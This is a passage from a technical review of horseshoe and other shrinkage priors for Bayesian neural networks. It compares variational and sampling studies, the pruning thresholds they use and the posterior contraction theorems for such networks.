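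The funnel also hurts variational inference. When the data carry no information about a unit, its posterior is the same as its prior. A factorised approximation treats the weights and the scale as independent. If it gives log s a variance v, even the best Gaussians for the weights add v to the divergence for every weight, so a unit with 14 incoming weights and v = 1 adds 14. The optimiser can avoid this penalty only by shrinking v to nearly zero, which leaves the approximation with almost no uncertainty about the scale.

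The remedy is the non-centred form, which writes each weight as a product:

$$w_u=\lambda_u\tau\,\beta_u,\qquad \beta_u\sim N(0,I)$$

The prior on w_u is unchanged, but β_u and the scales are now independent under the prior, so the extra divergence disappears. A small scale switches off the unit regardless of β_u.

Ghosh and Doshi-Velez tested the centred and non-centred forms on data generated by a network with two hidden units. They fitted the data with a network of 15 hidden units, and all versions classified the points well. The non-centred version shrank all but two units to almost zero, and did the same when they started with 100 units. The centred version did not recover the right structure.

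The half-Cauchy scales need a second rewriting. A log-normal approximation, the usual choice for positive quantities, fits Cauchy tails poorly, and a Cauchy approximation makes the gradients very noisy. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez therefore used the same inverse-gamma helper variables as the regression samplers. The best approximation for each helper has a known formula, so training alternates between gradient steps for the weights and scales and exact updates for the helpers. The 2017 paper states the inverse-gamma identity for the scale instead of its square, which would give heavier tails than the horseshoe. The follow-up has the correct version.

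### What the structured family adds

The follow-up, *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez, 2018), replaces the horseshoe with the regularised horseshoe, which limits how large the weights that escape shrinkage can become. It also deals with the dependence between the scale and β that remains in the non-centred form. If the data require a weight of about 2, a scale of 1 goes with β = 2 and a scale of 0.5 goes with β = 4. An approximation that treats the two as independent also combines 0.5 with 2 and 1 with 4, which gives weights of 1 and 4.

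Ghosh and colleagues put a layer's β values and the logarithms of its unit scales into one matrix and gave this matrix a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariance has two factors. The first describes dependence between units and is diagonal. The second describes dependence among the quantities belonging to a unit, and is a diagonal matrix plus the outer product of a vector with itself. That vector allows a unit's scale to be correlated with its weights. For a layer with 13 inputs and 500 units, their formula gives 528 variance parameters, compared with 7,000 for the factorised family, so the richer approximation takes only slightly more computation.

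On benchmark regressions with one layer of 500 units, the factorised and structured families predicted about equally well, but the structured family shrank surplus units much closer to zero, and more consistently across runs. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that under the factorised family the scales separated useful units from useless ones, but only the weights approached zero.

### The early results

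In 2017, the horseshoe network classified handwritten digits better than a network with a Gaussian prior, but worse than a rival with no sparsity in its prior and a structured approximation to the posterior. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez thought the approximation probably explained the rival's advantage. The rival also had a lower error on several small regression data sets. Its typical error was 2.72 against the horseshoe's 3.32 on the house-price data, and 0.54 against 1.99 on the building energy data. The 2018 version of the horseshoe network was competitive with this rival on most data sets while using far fewer units, and it did better when trained on only a tenth of the three smallest data sets.

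They also used these networks to learn how a simulated environment responds to actions, from a few hundred examples, and then trained a controller inside the learned model. The horseshoe improved the controller in all four comparisons with a Gaussian prior. But in one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, changing the architecture helped more than changing the prior. With one layer of 500 units, replacing the Gaussian with the horseshoe raised the score from −157 to −108. Keeping the Gaussian and switching to two layers of 100 units raised it to −23.

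### Choosing a threshold

Shrunken weights are "never actually zero", as Ghosh and colleagues put it, so someone has to decide which units to delete. Their rule removes a unit if

$$P(\lambda_u\tau<\delta)>0.9$$

under the fitted approximation, with δ = 10⁻³ for most data sets and 10⁻⁵ for the largest. Since both scales are log-normal, so is their product, and the probability has a formula. If the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 1, the rule removes a unit when its median scale is below about 0.28δ.

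The right δ depends on the prior and on the rest of the network. The 2018 experiments set b_g to 10⁻⁵. If b₀ was 1, as in 2017, about 98% of units have scales below 10⁻³ before seeing any data, compared with only 0.3% under the 2017 setting of b_g = 1. With ReLU units, dividing the weights into a unit by 1,000 and multiplying the weights out of it by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged, so a unit with a small incoming scale is not necessarily useless. Overweg and colleagues similarly noted that large weights in later layers can restore an input's influence. The priors on the later layers discourage such compensation but do not rule it out.

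Mouallem Rosa and Arbel (2026), in *SoU-RHS*, measured how much the threshold matters. They put a regularised horseshoe, with one scale per filter, on networks with six convolutional layers of equal width, and used the same deletion rule. The table shows how many filters survived on CIFAR-10 for the plain regularised horseshoe and for their modified method.

| Filters at the start | Plain, δ = 10⁻⁴ | Plain, 10⁻³ | Plain, 10⁻² | Modified, 10⁻⁴ | Modified, 10⁻³ | Modified, 10⁻² |
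|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | 768 | 667 | 203 | 202 | 199 |
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 1,536 | 952 | 449 | 205 | 203 |
| 3,072 | 3,072 | 2,643 | 205 | 711 | 209 | 207 |

Accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 87.3% in all 18 cases. Under the plain horseshoe, the same fitted network therefore appears to need either 3,072 filters or 205, depending on the user's choice of δ. At δ = 10⁻², the smallest starting network also kept more than three times as many filters as the largest.

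The modification changes the training objective. Ordinary variational inference gives the penalty for departing from the prior the same weight for every unknown, whereas Mouallem Rosa and Arbel multiply the penalty on the local scales by 10⁻⁹ and leave the others unchanged. The local scales then settle where the training loss is lowest, and those of surplus filters collapse towards zero. At that weight, however, the half-Cauchy prior on the local scales, which makes the prior a horseshoe, has practically no influence. The method works more like ordinary optimisation of the structure combined with approximate Bayesian inference for the weights, as they also describe it.

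Accuracy can collapse even when the number of filters kept changes little. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the modified method started from 1,536 filters and kept 576 at δ = 10⁻³, with 43.1% accuracy. At δ = 10⁻² it kept 547, and accuracy fell to 0.7%, about the level of guessing.

Mouallem Rosa and Arbel attribute the threshold problem to shrinkage itself, which leaves weak filters with small nonzero scales. But they used the fully factorised family, in which Ghosh and colleagues had already seen scales that do not approach zero. Their comparison does not include the structured family, which might have given the plain horseshoe a clearer gap between active and inactive filters.

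The modified method was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary dense network of 3,072 filters (87.3% against 89.9%), but it gave much better probabilities, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.38 against 0.75. Part of this gain may come from averaging, since the modified method averaged its predictions over 100 draws while the ordinary network made a single prediction. Averaging also offsets much of the reduction in computation. If the 209 remaining filters were spread evenly over the layers, one pass would take about 0.5% of the original arithmetic, and 100 passes would take about half of it.

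Retraining from scratch on the pruned architecture showed how much width alone hurts the performance of a Bayesian network with a Gaussian prior. With 209 filters instead of 3,072, that network improved from 78.5% to 82.2%, while the ordinary network dropped from 89.9% to 80.9%.

### Dividing a budget of variance

A horseshoe with one scale per unit removes units but treats all the inputs to a surviving unit alike. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, published eight months before the sticky ZigZag paper that shares two of its authors, add a second level. Each unit has a variance budget λ_u²τ², and random shares ξ divide it among the p incoming weights:

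$$w_{uj}\sim N(0,\lambda_u^2\tau^2\xi_{uj}),\qquad (\xi_{u1},\dots,\xi_{up})\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)$$

The shares sum to one, so a larger share for one input leaves less for the others. With ten inputs and α = 0.1, the value in Arnstad and colleagues' published code, the shares are typically as uneven as if about two inputs split the total equally. With a very large α, every input gets nearly the same share and the prior approaches the one-scale prior. Arnstad and colleagues try two versions. The Dirichlet horseshoe has half-Cauchy unit scales, and the Dirichlet Student's t has lighter-tailed unit scales with three degrees of freedom. Both use the regularisation that limits large weights.

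They sampled the posterior with NUTS, using four chains of 1,000 draws each, on networks with one hidden layer of 16 tanh units. The first test used a standard simulated function of ten inputs, five of which matter, with noise of standard deviation 1. The table gives the typical error on new points, averaged over five data sets. A perfect model would score about 1.

| Prior | Independent inputs, n = 100 | Correlated, n = 100 | Independent, n = 500 | Correlated, n = 500 |
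|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 2.55 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.36 | 1.85 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

All the sparse priors beat the Gaussian when data were scarce, and with 500 data points they were about equal. The Dirichlet horseshoe did worse than the simpler regularised horseshoe at n = 100, so its extra level of competition does not reliably improve predictions, but the priors did differ in pruning.

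### Pruning each draw or all draws at once

A posterior sample consists of thousands of networks. One can delete the smallest weights of each network separately, or average each weight's absolute size over all the networks and delete the weights with the smallest averages from every network. Arnstad and colleagues tried both and plotted the error at every level of sparsity instead of fixing a threshold.

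Deleting weights separately in each draw can give very different results from deleting them by their average size. Suppose that two weights are 3 and 0.01 in half the draws, and 0.01 and 3 in the other half. Deleting the smaller weight in each draw changes almost nothing. But both weights average about 1.5 in size, and deleting either one from every draw ruins half of the networks. The same problem arises with two identical inputs.

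Hidden units make it harder to average weights across chains. Reordering the units in a layer of 16 tanh units and flipping their signs gives about 10¹⁸ equivalent copies of the layer, and four chains started separately will usually settle in different copies. The fifth unit in one chain then has no relation to the fifth unit in another, so averaging over the chains mixes unrelated weights. An input that is useless to every unit is useless in every copy, so averaging should better preserve the sparsity from a prior that removes the same inputs from all units.

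The results fit this explanation. On data about the age of abalone, with eight strongly correlated measurements, Arnstad and colleagues could delete about 90% of the weights under the Dirichlet horseshoe before the error rose, choosing the weights separately for each posterior draw. Under the Gaussian and the regularised horseshoe, the error began to rise when 40–50% were deleted. When they used a single mask for all draws, performance worsened quickly under the regularised horseshoe but remained stable over a much wider range of deletion under the Dirichlet horseshoe. Networks fitted with the Dirichlet horseshoe also had far more near-zero connections from the inputs.

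Someone who wants a smaller network needs the single mask. Pruning each posterior draw separately keeps the uncertainty about which weights matter, but it leaves a different set of connections in each of the 4,000 networks.

### Models without a likelihood, and models with extra noise

Some networks generate random outputs, such as possible weather forecasts, by transforming noise. They have no formula for the probability of an observed output, so Bayes' theorem does not apply directly. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (Sinha Roy, Robert and Dutta, 2026) replaces the log-likelihood with the energy score, which is better when a model's random outputs fall close to the observed one and are suitably spread out. Each weight has its own horseshoe scale. The sampler alternates between drawing the scales exactly and updating the weights approximately using noisy gradients, with no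 accept-or-reject step to correct the errors.

They first tested it on linear regressions with 50 data points and up to 3,000 coefficients. At the largest size, one step took 0.03 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for an exact Gibbs sampler. The exact sampler's time grew roughly with the cube of the number of coefficients, which suggests it did not use Bhattacharya, Chakraborty and Mallick's method. That method needs only about 7.5 million multiplications per step at the largest size.

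Sinha Roy and colleagues also report a better log-likelihood for their sampler, −1.612 per observation at d = 3,000. With a noise variance of 4, that is the highest possible value, reached only when the model reproduces every output exactly. The true coefficients would average about −2.11. The draws have therefore fitted the noise. The paper gives no errors for the coefficients.

In the network experiment, a model with about 33,000 parameters predicts the next state of a simulated one-legged robot after training on up to 1,000 observations. Under the horseshoe, the average R² was −3.1 with 50 observations and −0.5 with 1,000, so the model still predicted worse than a constant equal to the mean. Under a Gaussian prior, R² was around −3 × 10¹⁰. The Gaussian chains cannot have reached their posterior, because their energy score was about 70,000 per observation on new data, and halving all the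 weights would have raised the log posterior by tens of millions while lowering the log prior probability by at most about 23,000. The comparison therefore reflects the sampler more than the two priors. Sinha Roy and colleagues do not prune, so they need no threshold.

Sheinkman and Wade (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Bow tie Neural Networks with Shrinkage*, changed the network instead. A ReLU unit multiplies its input z by a switch that is on when z is positive. In a bow tie network, the switch is on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), and each unit's output includes Gaussian noise. Adding one more helper variable per unit and data point makes the weights Gaussian given everything else, as in regression. Variational inference can then update each factor with an exact formula, without assuming the factor's shape. The global–local priors come from a family that includes the Laplace and Student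 distributions, with one scale per weight and one per layer. As in Piccioli and colleagues' similar approach, the posterior is for the noisier network.

Sheinkman and Wade remove units after fitting, using a selection rule that controls the Bayesian false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the units it selects. The user sets a tolerable error rate instead of a cut-off for the scale. The rule still needs a definition of an inactive unit, because under a continuous prior no unit is exactly off.

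### Which studies sample the posterior

| Study | What a local scale covers | Computation | How weights become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and Doshi-Velez | Weights entering a unit | Variational, factorised | No rule, only a comparison of weight sizes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Weights entering a unit | Variational, factorised and structured | Threshold on the unit's scale |
| Overweg and colleagues | Weights leaving an input | Variational, factorised | No exact zeros; training suppresses inputs |
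| Sheinkman and Wade | Each weight | Variational, structured | False discovery rate for units |
| Mouallem Rosa and Arbel | Weights of a filter | Variational, local scales nearly optimised | Threshold on the filter's scale |
| Arnstad and colleagues | Weights entering a unit, with a share for each | NUTS | Smallest weights, per draw or overall |
| Sinha Roy and colleagues | Each weight | Approximate stochastic-gradient sampling | No pruning |

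Five of the seven studies use variational inference, so their results reflect both the prior and the approximation. The approximation matters most for weights that may or may not be zero. In the one-weight example at y = 4, the horseshoe posterior has a large cluster near 4 and a smaller one at zero. A log-normal scale multiplied by an independent Gaussian cannot reproduce both clusters, so the fitted distribution has to blur them together or drop one. Mouallem Rosa and Arbel also cap the weight of the whole penalty at one half, which is equivalent to squaring the likelihood. Even before any approximation, their target is therefore a tempered posterior that counts every image twice.

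Only the NUTS study uses an asymptotically exact sampler, and its diagnostics differ sharply between priors. NUTS flags a divergence when its numerical path breaks down, usually because the posterior curves too steeply for the step size. Frequent divergences mean that the sampler may be missing part of the distribution. In longer runs than those used for the main results, the reported ratio of divergences to draws was at most 0.007 for the regularised horseshoe but between 0.16 and 0.59 for the two Dirichlet priors. Arnstad and colleagues computed the agreement between chains only for the network's outputs, where it looked good, and the diagnostics for the weights were weaker. Smaller steps and other settings improved the diagnostics without noticeably changing the predictions. This supports the error table more than the pruning results, which depend on the weights.

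## Which guarantees survive without exact zeros

The last premise in the argument for continuous priors is that they keep most of what was valuable in the spike-and-slab posterior. We can test this with theorems, without computing either posterior, but the theorems on the horseshoe mostly concern a much simpler model than a neural network.

### Many means, most of them zero

In the model with one observation per coefficient and unit noise, if k of the d coefficients are nonzero, no method can guarantee a total squared error much below 2k log(d/k). For d = 10,000 and k = 100 this is 921, whereas using the raw observations as estimates gives an expected error of 10,000.

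van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2014), in *The Horseshoe Estimator*, proved that the posterior mean under a horseshoe with global scale τ has a squared error of at most a constant times

$$k\log\frac1\tau+(d-k)\,\tau\sqrt{\log\frac1\tau}$$

The term with k is the error on real effects. The horseshoe pulls observations below about √(2 log(1/τ)) most of the way to zero, so the squared error on each real effect can reach about 2 log(1/τ). The rest of the error comes from zero coefficients with unusually large noise. With τ = k/d, the worst-case total is at most about twice the minimax error. The horseshoe's infinite peak at zero shrinks small observations much as the point mass would, and its heavy tails leave large observations nearly unchanged.

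A prior with a sharp peak at zero does not guarantee fast posterior contraction. Under a Laplace prior, the posterior mode (the Lasso) is close to minimax, but the full posterior contracts much more slowly. With d = 10,000, suppressing the noise takes a Laplace rate parameter of about √(2 log d) = 4.3, which leaves each zero coefficient with a posterior variance of about 0.09. These variances add up to roughly 900, while the minimax squared error for k = 10 is 138.

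The spread of the horseshoe posterior also depends on τ. Van der Pas and colleagues recommend τ = (k/d)√log(d/k), which is 0.021 for k = 100. With τ = (k/d)² = 0.0001, the posterior mean keeps its near-minimax error, but the posterior can become too narrow. When all 100 real effects are half as large as √(2 log(1/τ)), the posterior's total variance is only about a tenth of the squared error of its mean, ignoring logarithmic factors.

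In practice k is unknown. *Adaptive posterior contraction rates for the horseshoe* (van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2017) showed that one can either put a prior on τ or estimate it as the value that makes the observations most probable, with τ restricted to between 1/d and 1 in both cases. The posterior then contracts at the rate √(k log d), which for d = 10,000 and k = 100 is only √2 times the rate for known k. A half-Cauchy prior truncated to this interval qualifies if k is at least a multiple of log d. In sparser problems, the proven bound is larger by another factor of √log d. The theorem does not cover the usual half-Cauchy prior, which has no upper limit. In the paper's simulations, the large values of τ that this prior allows did not improve the estimates.

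### Where the horseshoe's intervals fail

van der Pas, Szabó and van der Vaart (2016), in *Uncertainty quantification for the horseshoe*, studied whether the horseshoe's credible intervals contain the true coefficients. Once widened by a constant factor, the intervals contain nearly all coefficients no larger than a multiple of τ, and nearly all those clearly above the detection threshold √(2 log(1/τ)). For a coefficient in between, the probability of coverage goes to zero, and no constant widening repairs it.

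Suppose τ = 0.1, so the threshold is 2.1, and the true coefficient is 2. Even if the noise is zero, so the observation is also 2, the posterior mean is 0.25 and the 95% interval centred on it runs from −1.1 to 1.6.

Exact zeros would not have helped, since the spike-and-slab prior from the one-weight example gives an interval from −1.1 to 1.4. For a coefficient of 10 observed exactly, that prior gives an interval from 3.6 to 6.4 because its Gaussian slab has light tails, while the horseshoe's interval is centred on 9.8.

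A general theorem shows that if a method's confidence sets are reliable for every coefficient vector, their squared diameter must be at least of order √d. For d = 1,000,000 this is 1,000, whereas the minimax error for k = 10 is of order k log(d/k) = 115. Any method whose sets become small for sparse vectors must therefore be unreliable for some vectors. The raw observation plus or minus 1.96 has guaranteed coverage, but this interval is no narrower when the vector is sparse. Van der Pas and colleagues prove that the horseshoe's credible balls for the whole vector are reliable, after their radius is enlarged by a constant factor, if a fixed fraction of the nonzero coefficients exceeds the detection threshold.

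### Continuous priors that imitate the spike

In a network, errors in small weights multiply from layer to layer, so a weight must be much smaller than in the one-observation model before it is as good as zero. Lee and Lee (2022), in *Asymptotic Properties for Bayesian Neural Network in Besov Space*, calculated how small. For L layers of width W, weights of size at most B ≥ 1 and a target error ε, their cut-off is

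$$a=\frac{\varepsilon}{72\,L\,B^{L-1}(W+1)^{L}}$$

Their theorem gives near-minimax contraction for independent weights under a continuous prior that meets three conditions, where k is the number of nonzero weights in the sparse network that approximates the true function:

- A weight exceeds a in size with a probability of at most k/d, but not far below it.
- The density is not too small at the largest values that the approximating network needs.
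- Weights far beyond those values are extremely rare.

The condition on mass near zero makes the prior behave like a spike-and-slab prior, so that roughly k of the d weights are large enough to matter. Lee and Lee worked out a mixture of two Gaussians for curves with a single input. With 10,000 data points and a very rough curve, the network has 45 layers of 2,950 units. The wide Gaussian has standard deviation 0.80, and the narrow one, which holds 98% of the weights, has standard deviation 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸³. Lee and Lee say this prior is numerically indistinguishable from a spike-and-slab prior. In single-precision arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, a computer would store the narrow weights as exact zeros. As with Sun and colleagues' spike, a sampler would practically never switch a weight on, so the theorem covers a continuous prior with the same computational problem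 as the point mass. Lee and Lee call their results not yet practical, though they report that much smaller networks approximate their test curves well.

The 2025 paper by Lee and colleagues extends the theorem to functions with more structure. It requires almost all the prior probability to lie within n^(−L) of zero, where n is the number of data points and L is the number of layers. With 1,000 data points and ten layers, that distance is 10⁻³⁰. The paper's example is again a mixture, in which each of the d weights comes from the wide component with probability 1/d. Under this prior, an average of one weight in the entire network comes from the wide component.

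Lee and colleagues state that the horseshoe does not satisfy their conditions directly. Even with a global scale of 10⁻⁵, it puts less than 10⁻²³ of its probability within 10⁻³⁰ of zero. A much smaller global scale would put enough probability there, but the theorem also requires tails that fall exponentially, and the horseshoe's tails fall like 1/θ² at every scale. Most of the horseshoe networks in the previous section also violate the theorem's assumption of independent weights, because they share a scale among all the weights into a unit. The theorem therefore does not cover the shrinkage prior that researchers use most, and Lee and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

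Both theorems in their basic form need a network whose size depends on the unknown smoothness. Lee and Lee offer no way around this for continuous priors. Lee and colleagues put a prior on the width, but this makes the number of weights random again, and avoiding that was one reason to use continuous priors.

### Heavy tails on an over-wide network

Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, found a continuous prior that adapts without choosing the network's size. Each weight is a tiny constant times a heavy-tailed random number:

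$$\theta_j=\sigma\,\zeta_j,\qquad \log\frac1\sigma=(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)}$$

Here δ is a small positive number, and the ζⱼ are independent draws from a distribution such as the Cauchy or Student. The network has width √n and a depth of about log n. With n = 1,000 data points and δ close to zero, it has seven layers of 32 units, and σ is about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

With such a small σ, nearly all weights are negligible unless the data require otherwise. The heavy tails leave enough prior probability for the exceptions. A Cauchy weight with this σ falls between 0.9 and 1.1 with probability about e⁻⁵⁰, compared with about exp(−10⁴¹) for a Gaussian weight with the same σ. Each weight that the approximating network needs lowers the log prior probability by about (log n)². The contraction proof still works because the number of needed weights is of order nε², apart from logarithms, where ε is the contraction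 rate. The unneeded weights stay tiny and barely lower the log prior probability. Castillo and Egels call this "soft selection".

The width √n works for every smoothness. With p inputs and smoothness α, a fully connected network needs a width of order

$$n^{\frac{p}{2(2\alpha+p)}}$$

and this exponent is always below one half. For a million data points, two inputs and α = 1, the required width is about 32, and the prior uses 1,000. If the fixed width grew more slowly than √n, the network would be too small for sufficiently rough functions.

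Under this prior, the tempered posterior contracts at the near-minimax rate, and the prior doesn't have to be tuned to the smoothness or the effective number of inputs. The result covers functions composed of simpler ones, functions that are smoother in some inputs than in others, and inputs that lie on a lower-dimensional surface. For the last two cases, the proof uses a width equal to the sample size n instead of √n, because the sparse approximating networks it relies on are wider. With 60,000 training images, each layer would have 60,000 units and the network would have tens of billions of weights.

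The same rate holds for a mean-field approximation that gives each weight only a location and a scale. The user does not have to fit inclusion probabilities or choose a sparsity level. This theorem requires a prior with finite variance, which excludes the Cauchy but allows, for example, a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom. Like the variational theorems for the spike-and-slab prior, it applies to the best approximation in the variational family, which training may not find. Castillo and Egels run no experiments and note that most variational algorithms assume Gaussian priors.

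The scale is a practical concern, as it was for Lee and Lee, because with 60,000 data points σ is below 10⁻⁵², too small for single precision. The theorem for the full tempered posterior also allows scales that depend on a weight's position. For the weight between unit i of one layer and unit j of the next, log(1/σ) can be as small as (log max(i, j))^(2(1+δ)). With δ close to zero, the scale is 1 for the weight between the first units, 0.005 if the larger index is 10, and 6 × 10⁻⁶ if it is 32. Castillo and Egels suggest this could help with small data sets. Position-dependent scales would also make copies of a network with reordered units unequally probable, although the copies would still exist.

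### Why the theorem uses a tempered posterior

The usual contraction proof needs a set of networks that holds all but a fraction e^(−nε²) of the prior probability without containing too many different functions. In the earlier example with a million data points, nε² is 1,000. The probability that a Cauchy weight exceeds a given size falls to e^(−1000) only when that size is about 10³⁵⁰. The set would have to include networks with weights this large, so it would contain far too many functions.

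Raising the likelihood to a power β below one avoids the problem. Let Δ be the distance ‖f − f₀‖ₙ between a wrong function f and the true function f₀. With unit noise, averaging over possible data sets gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{p(D\mid f)}{p(D\mid f_0)}\right)^{\beta}\right]=e^{-\beta(1-\beta)\,n\Delta^2/2}$$

For β = 1/2, the average is e^(−nΔ²/8) for every wrong function, so their combined contribution, weighted by the prior, is small no matter how many there are. The proof then only has to show that the prior gives enough probability to functions near f₀. For β = 1, the average is one, so the proof also has to control how many wrong functions could fit the noise by chance.

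Tempering with β = 1/2 makes the error bars in a simple model √2 times as wide. Practitioners often use a power above one instead, because this improves predictions under Gaussian priors. Castillo and Egels cite experiments in which heavy-tailed priors largely remove the need for this, but their theorems don't cover powers above one or identify the best β below one.

Their result for the ordinary posterior (β = 1) requires an unusual prior on the noise variance v. It is a gamma distribution with shape (1 − b)n/2 + 1 and rate b, for some b between 0 and 1. With 1,000 data points and b = 1/2, this prior is centred near 500, whatever the true noise is. Some algebra shows what it does. If R is the sum of squared residuals, the likelihood times the prior is proportional to

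$$v^{-n/2}e^{-R/(2v)}\cdot v^{(1-b)n/2}e^{-bv}\;\propto\;\left[(bv)^{-n/2}\,e^{-R/(2bv)}\right]^{b}e^{-bv}$$

The bracket is the Gaussian likelihood with noise variance bv, raised to the power b. The ordinary posterior under this prior is therefore exactly a tempered posterior with an exponential prior on bv. The tempering now comes from the prior instead of the likelihood, and the estimated v is too large by a factor of about 1/b.

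Castillo and Egels conjecture that their theorems also hold for the ordinary posterior with a known noise variance. In earlier simulations with simpler models and the same kind of prior, Agapiou and Castillo found no visible change as β rose from 1/2 to 1.

### Gaussian weights and no sparsity

Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, prove near-minimax contraction for the ordinary posterior with independent standard Gaussian weights and no sparsity. Earlier proofs needed sparsity only because of the shape of their networks. In the example with a million data points and two inputs, and ignoring constants, a fully connected network with 32 units per layer has about 1,000 connections between adjacent layers. The sparse network has 1,000 units per layer but uses about the same number of connections, and the two approximate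 the function equally well.

The known fully connected approximations were an obstacle for Gaussian priors because their weights grow with the network. In this example, some weights could be as large as 32, where a standard Gaussian has a density of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰. Kong and Kim constructed an approximation with bounded weights. Their construction can spread a large factor over many layers because scale can be moved between ReLU layers without changing the function. A factor of 1,000 spread over 14 layers is about 1.6 per layer.

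Kong and Kim's condition on the prior is mild. For any κ, the prior density must be at least δ^d everywhere on the cube [−κ, κ]^d, where d is the number of weights and δ does not depend on d. Gaussian and Laplace priors qualify, and so does a horseshoe with a fixed global scale. They also mention the horseshoe with one scale per unit, and say that most hierarchical priors of this kind qualify. Horseshoe networks therefore have a contraction guarantee, but it comes from choosing the right width in advance, and the proof does not use the prior's shrinkage.

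The right width depends on the unknown smoothness. To adapt, Kong and Kim give width r a prior probability proportional to

$$e^{-(\log n)^5 r^2}$$

With 1,000 data points, this penalty makes two units per layer e^47,000 times less probable than one. If the true function's mean square equals the noise variance, a perfect fit raises the log-likelihood by only about 500. By this arithmetic, the posterior would keep a single unit per layer until there are about five million data points. Because the width is random, the number of weights also varies, so Kong and Kim suggest reversible-jump MCMC or masks on the hidden units, which samplers with exact zeros also use.

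| Theorem | Weights | Width | Posterior | Unknown smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee | Continuous, nearly all mass at zero | Set from the smoothness | Ordinary | Not covered |
| Lee and colleagues | Same, with exponential tails | Set from the smoothness, or random | Ordinary | Prior on width |
| Castillo and Egels | Heavy-tailed with a tiny scale | √n or n | Tempered, or ordinary with a special noise prior | Automatic |
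| Kong and Kim | Gaussian and most others | Set from the smoothness, or random | Ordinary | Prior on width |

Sparse weights are thus unnecessary for a near-minimax rate if the network already has the right size. If the size is unknown, these proofs either put a prior on the width or fix a large width and make nearly all weights negligible. A spike-and-slab prior handles an unknown size by choosing among sets of nonzero weights. Continuous priors can avoid the point mass at zero, but the theorems still require some way to control how much of the network is in use.

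### What has no replacement

Contraction theorems do not cover inclusion probabilities, which are always one under a continuous prior. One substitute is the probability that a weight's magnitude exceeds a threshold c, but this probability depends on c. For the horseshoe with τ = 0.1 and an observation of 2, it is 0.85 for c = 0.01, 0.44 for c = 0.1 and 0.10 for c = 1. The spike-and-slab prior in the one-weight example gives an inclusion probability of 0.18 without a threshold, although this value depends on the width of the slab.

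The horseshoe's intervals can be used to decide whether a coefficient is nonzero. Van der Pas and colleagues show that calling a coefficient a discovery when its interval excludes zero keeps the share of false discoveries close to zero in the one-observation model. This rule misses effects below the detection threshold. It also doesn't give joint probabilities, such as the probability that at least one of two correlated inputs matters, which a spike-and-slab posterior gives directly.

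A continuous posterior also sets no weight to exactly zero, so a sparse network requires a pruning threshold. Lee and Lee's cut-off guarantees that deleting weights of smaller magnitude changes the function by less than the target error, but in their examples the cut-off is around 10⁻¹⁷⁰ or smaller. The thresholds researchers use in practice, such as 10⁻³, have no such guarantee. Sun and colleagues' theorem on recovering the true connections requires what is effectively a point mass at zero.

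There is little theory about the uncertainty of a network's predictions under either kind of prior. Wang and Ročková's coverage results for the spike-and-slab posterior concern two averages of the function, and none of the four papers in the table proves that its credible intervals have the right coverage. Kong and Kim expect results from simpler Bayesian regression models to carry over to networks but have not proved it.

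## Measuring the distance between the computed and the ideal posterior

The contraction theorems describe the exact posterior, but a user only has the output of a program that ran for a limited time. That output can differ from the truth in several ways, and each must be measured separately.

| From | To | Cause of the gap | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | Exact posterior | Limited data, unsuitable prior | Contraction and coverage theorems |
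| Exact posterior | Substitute target | Continuous prior, tempering, mean-field family | Models small enough to solve exactly |
| Substitute target | Finite run | Poor starting point, too few steps, numerical error | Several chains, effective sample size, a network with known weights |
| Finite run | Predictions | Differences in the weights that may or may not affect the output | Comparing predictions, scores on new data |

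These gaps can't be summed into one number because the tools measure them in different units. A contraction rate is an error in the function's values, while the usual measure for a variational approximation is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example with two identical inputs, dropping one of the two explanations adds about 0.69 to the divergence but barely changes the predictions.

Replacing the target can have a large effect that the theorems do not register. In the one-weight example at y = 4, the inclusion probability is 0.81. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/2 changes the ratio that favours a nonzero weight from

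$$\frac{e^{y^2/4}}{\sqrt2}=38.6\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sqrt{\tfrac23}\;e^{y^2/12}=3.1$$

and the inclusion probability drops to 0.26. Squaring the likelihood, as Mouallem Rosa and Arbel's training objective in effect does, raises it above 0.999. Contraction theorems give the half-power posterior the same rate as the ordinary one, apart from logarithmic factors.

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between a sampler's target and its finite run into three parts. Initialization error remains if the chain still depends on its starting point. Monte Carlo error comes from averaging over a limited number of draws. Discretization error arises because a computer follows a curved path in finite steps. HMC removes it by accepting or rejecting each move, but the other two errors cannot be removed completely in a finite run.

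### When an approximation still counts as Bayesian

A well-known argument for exact Bayesian inference is that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a person who is 60% sure that an input matters and 60% sure that it does not would pay 1.20 for two bets that together return 1.

Farquhar (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, points out that this kind of argument only sorts reasoning into rational and irrational. Every approximation counts as irrational, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a good approximation to a bad one. We also can't rank approximations by how restrictive their assumptions seem. The thesis shows that a network with three sufficiently wide layers can express almost any distribution over predictions even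 with a mean-field distribution over the weights, which seems very restrictive because it treats them as independent.

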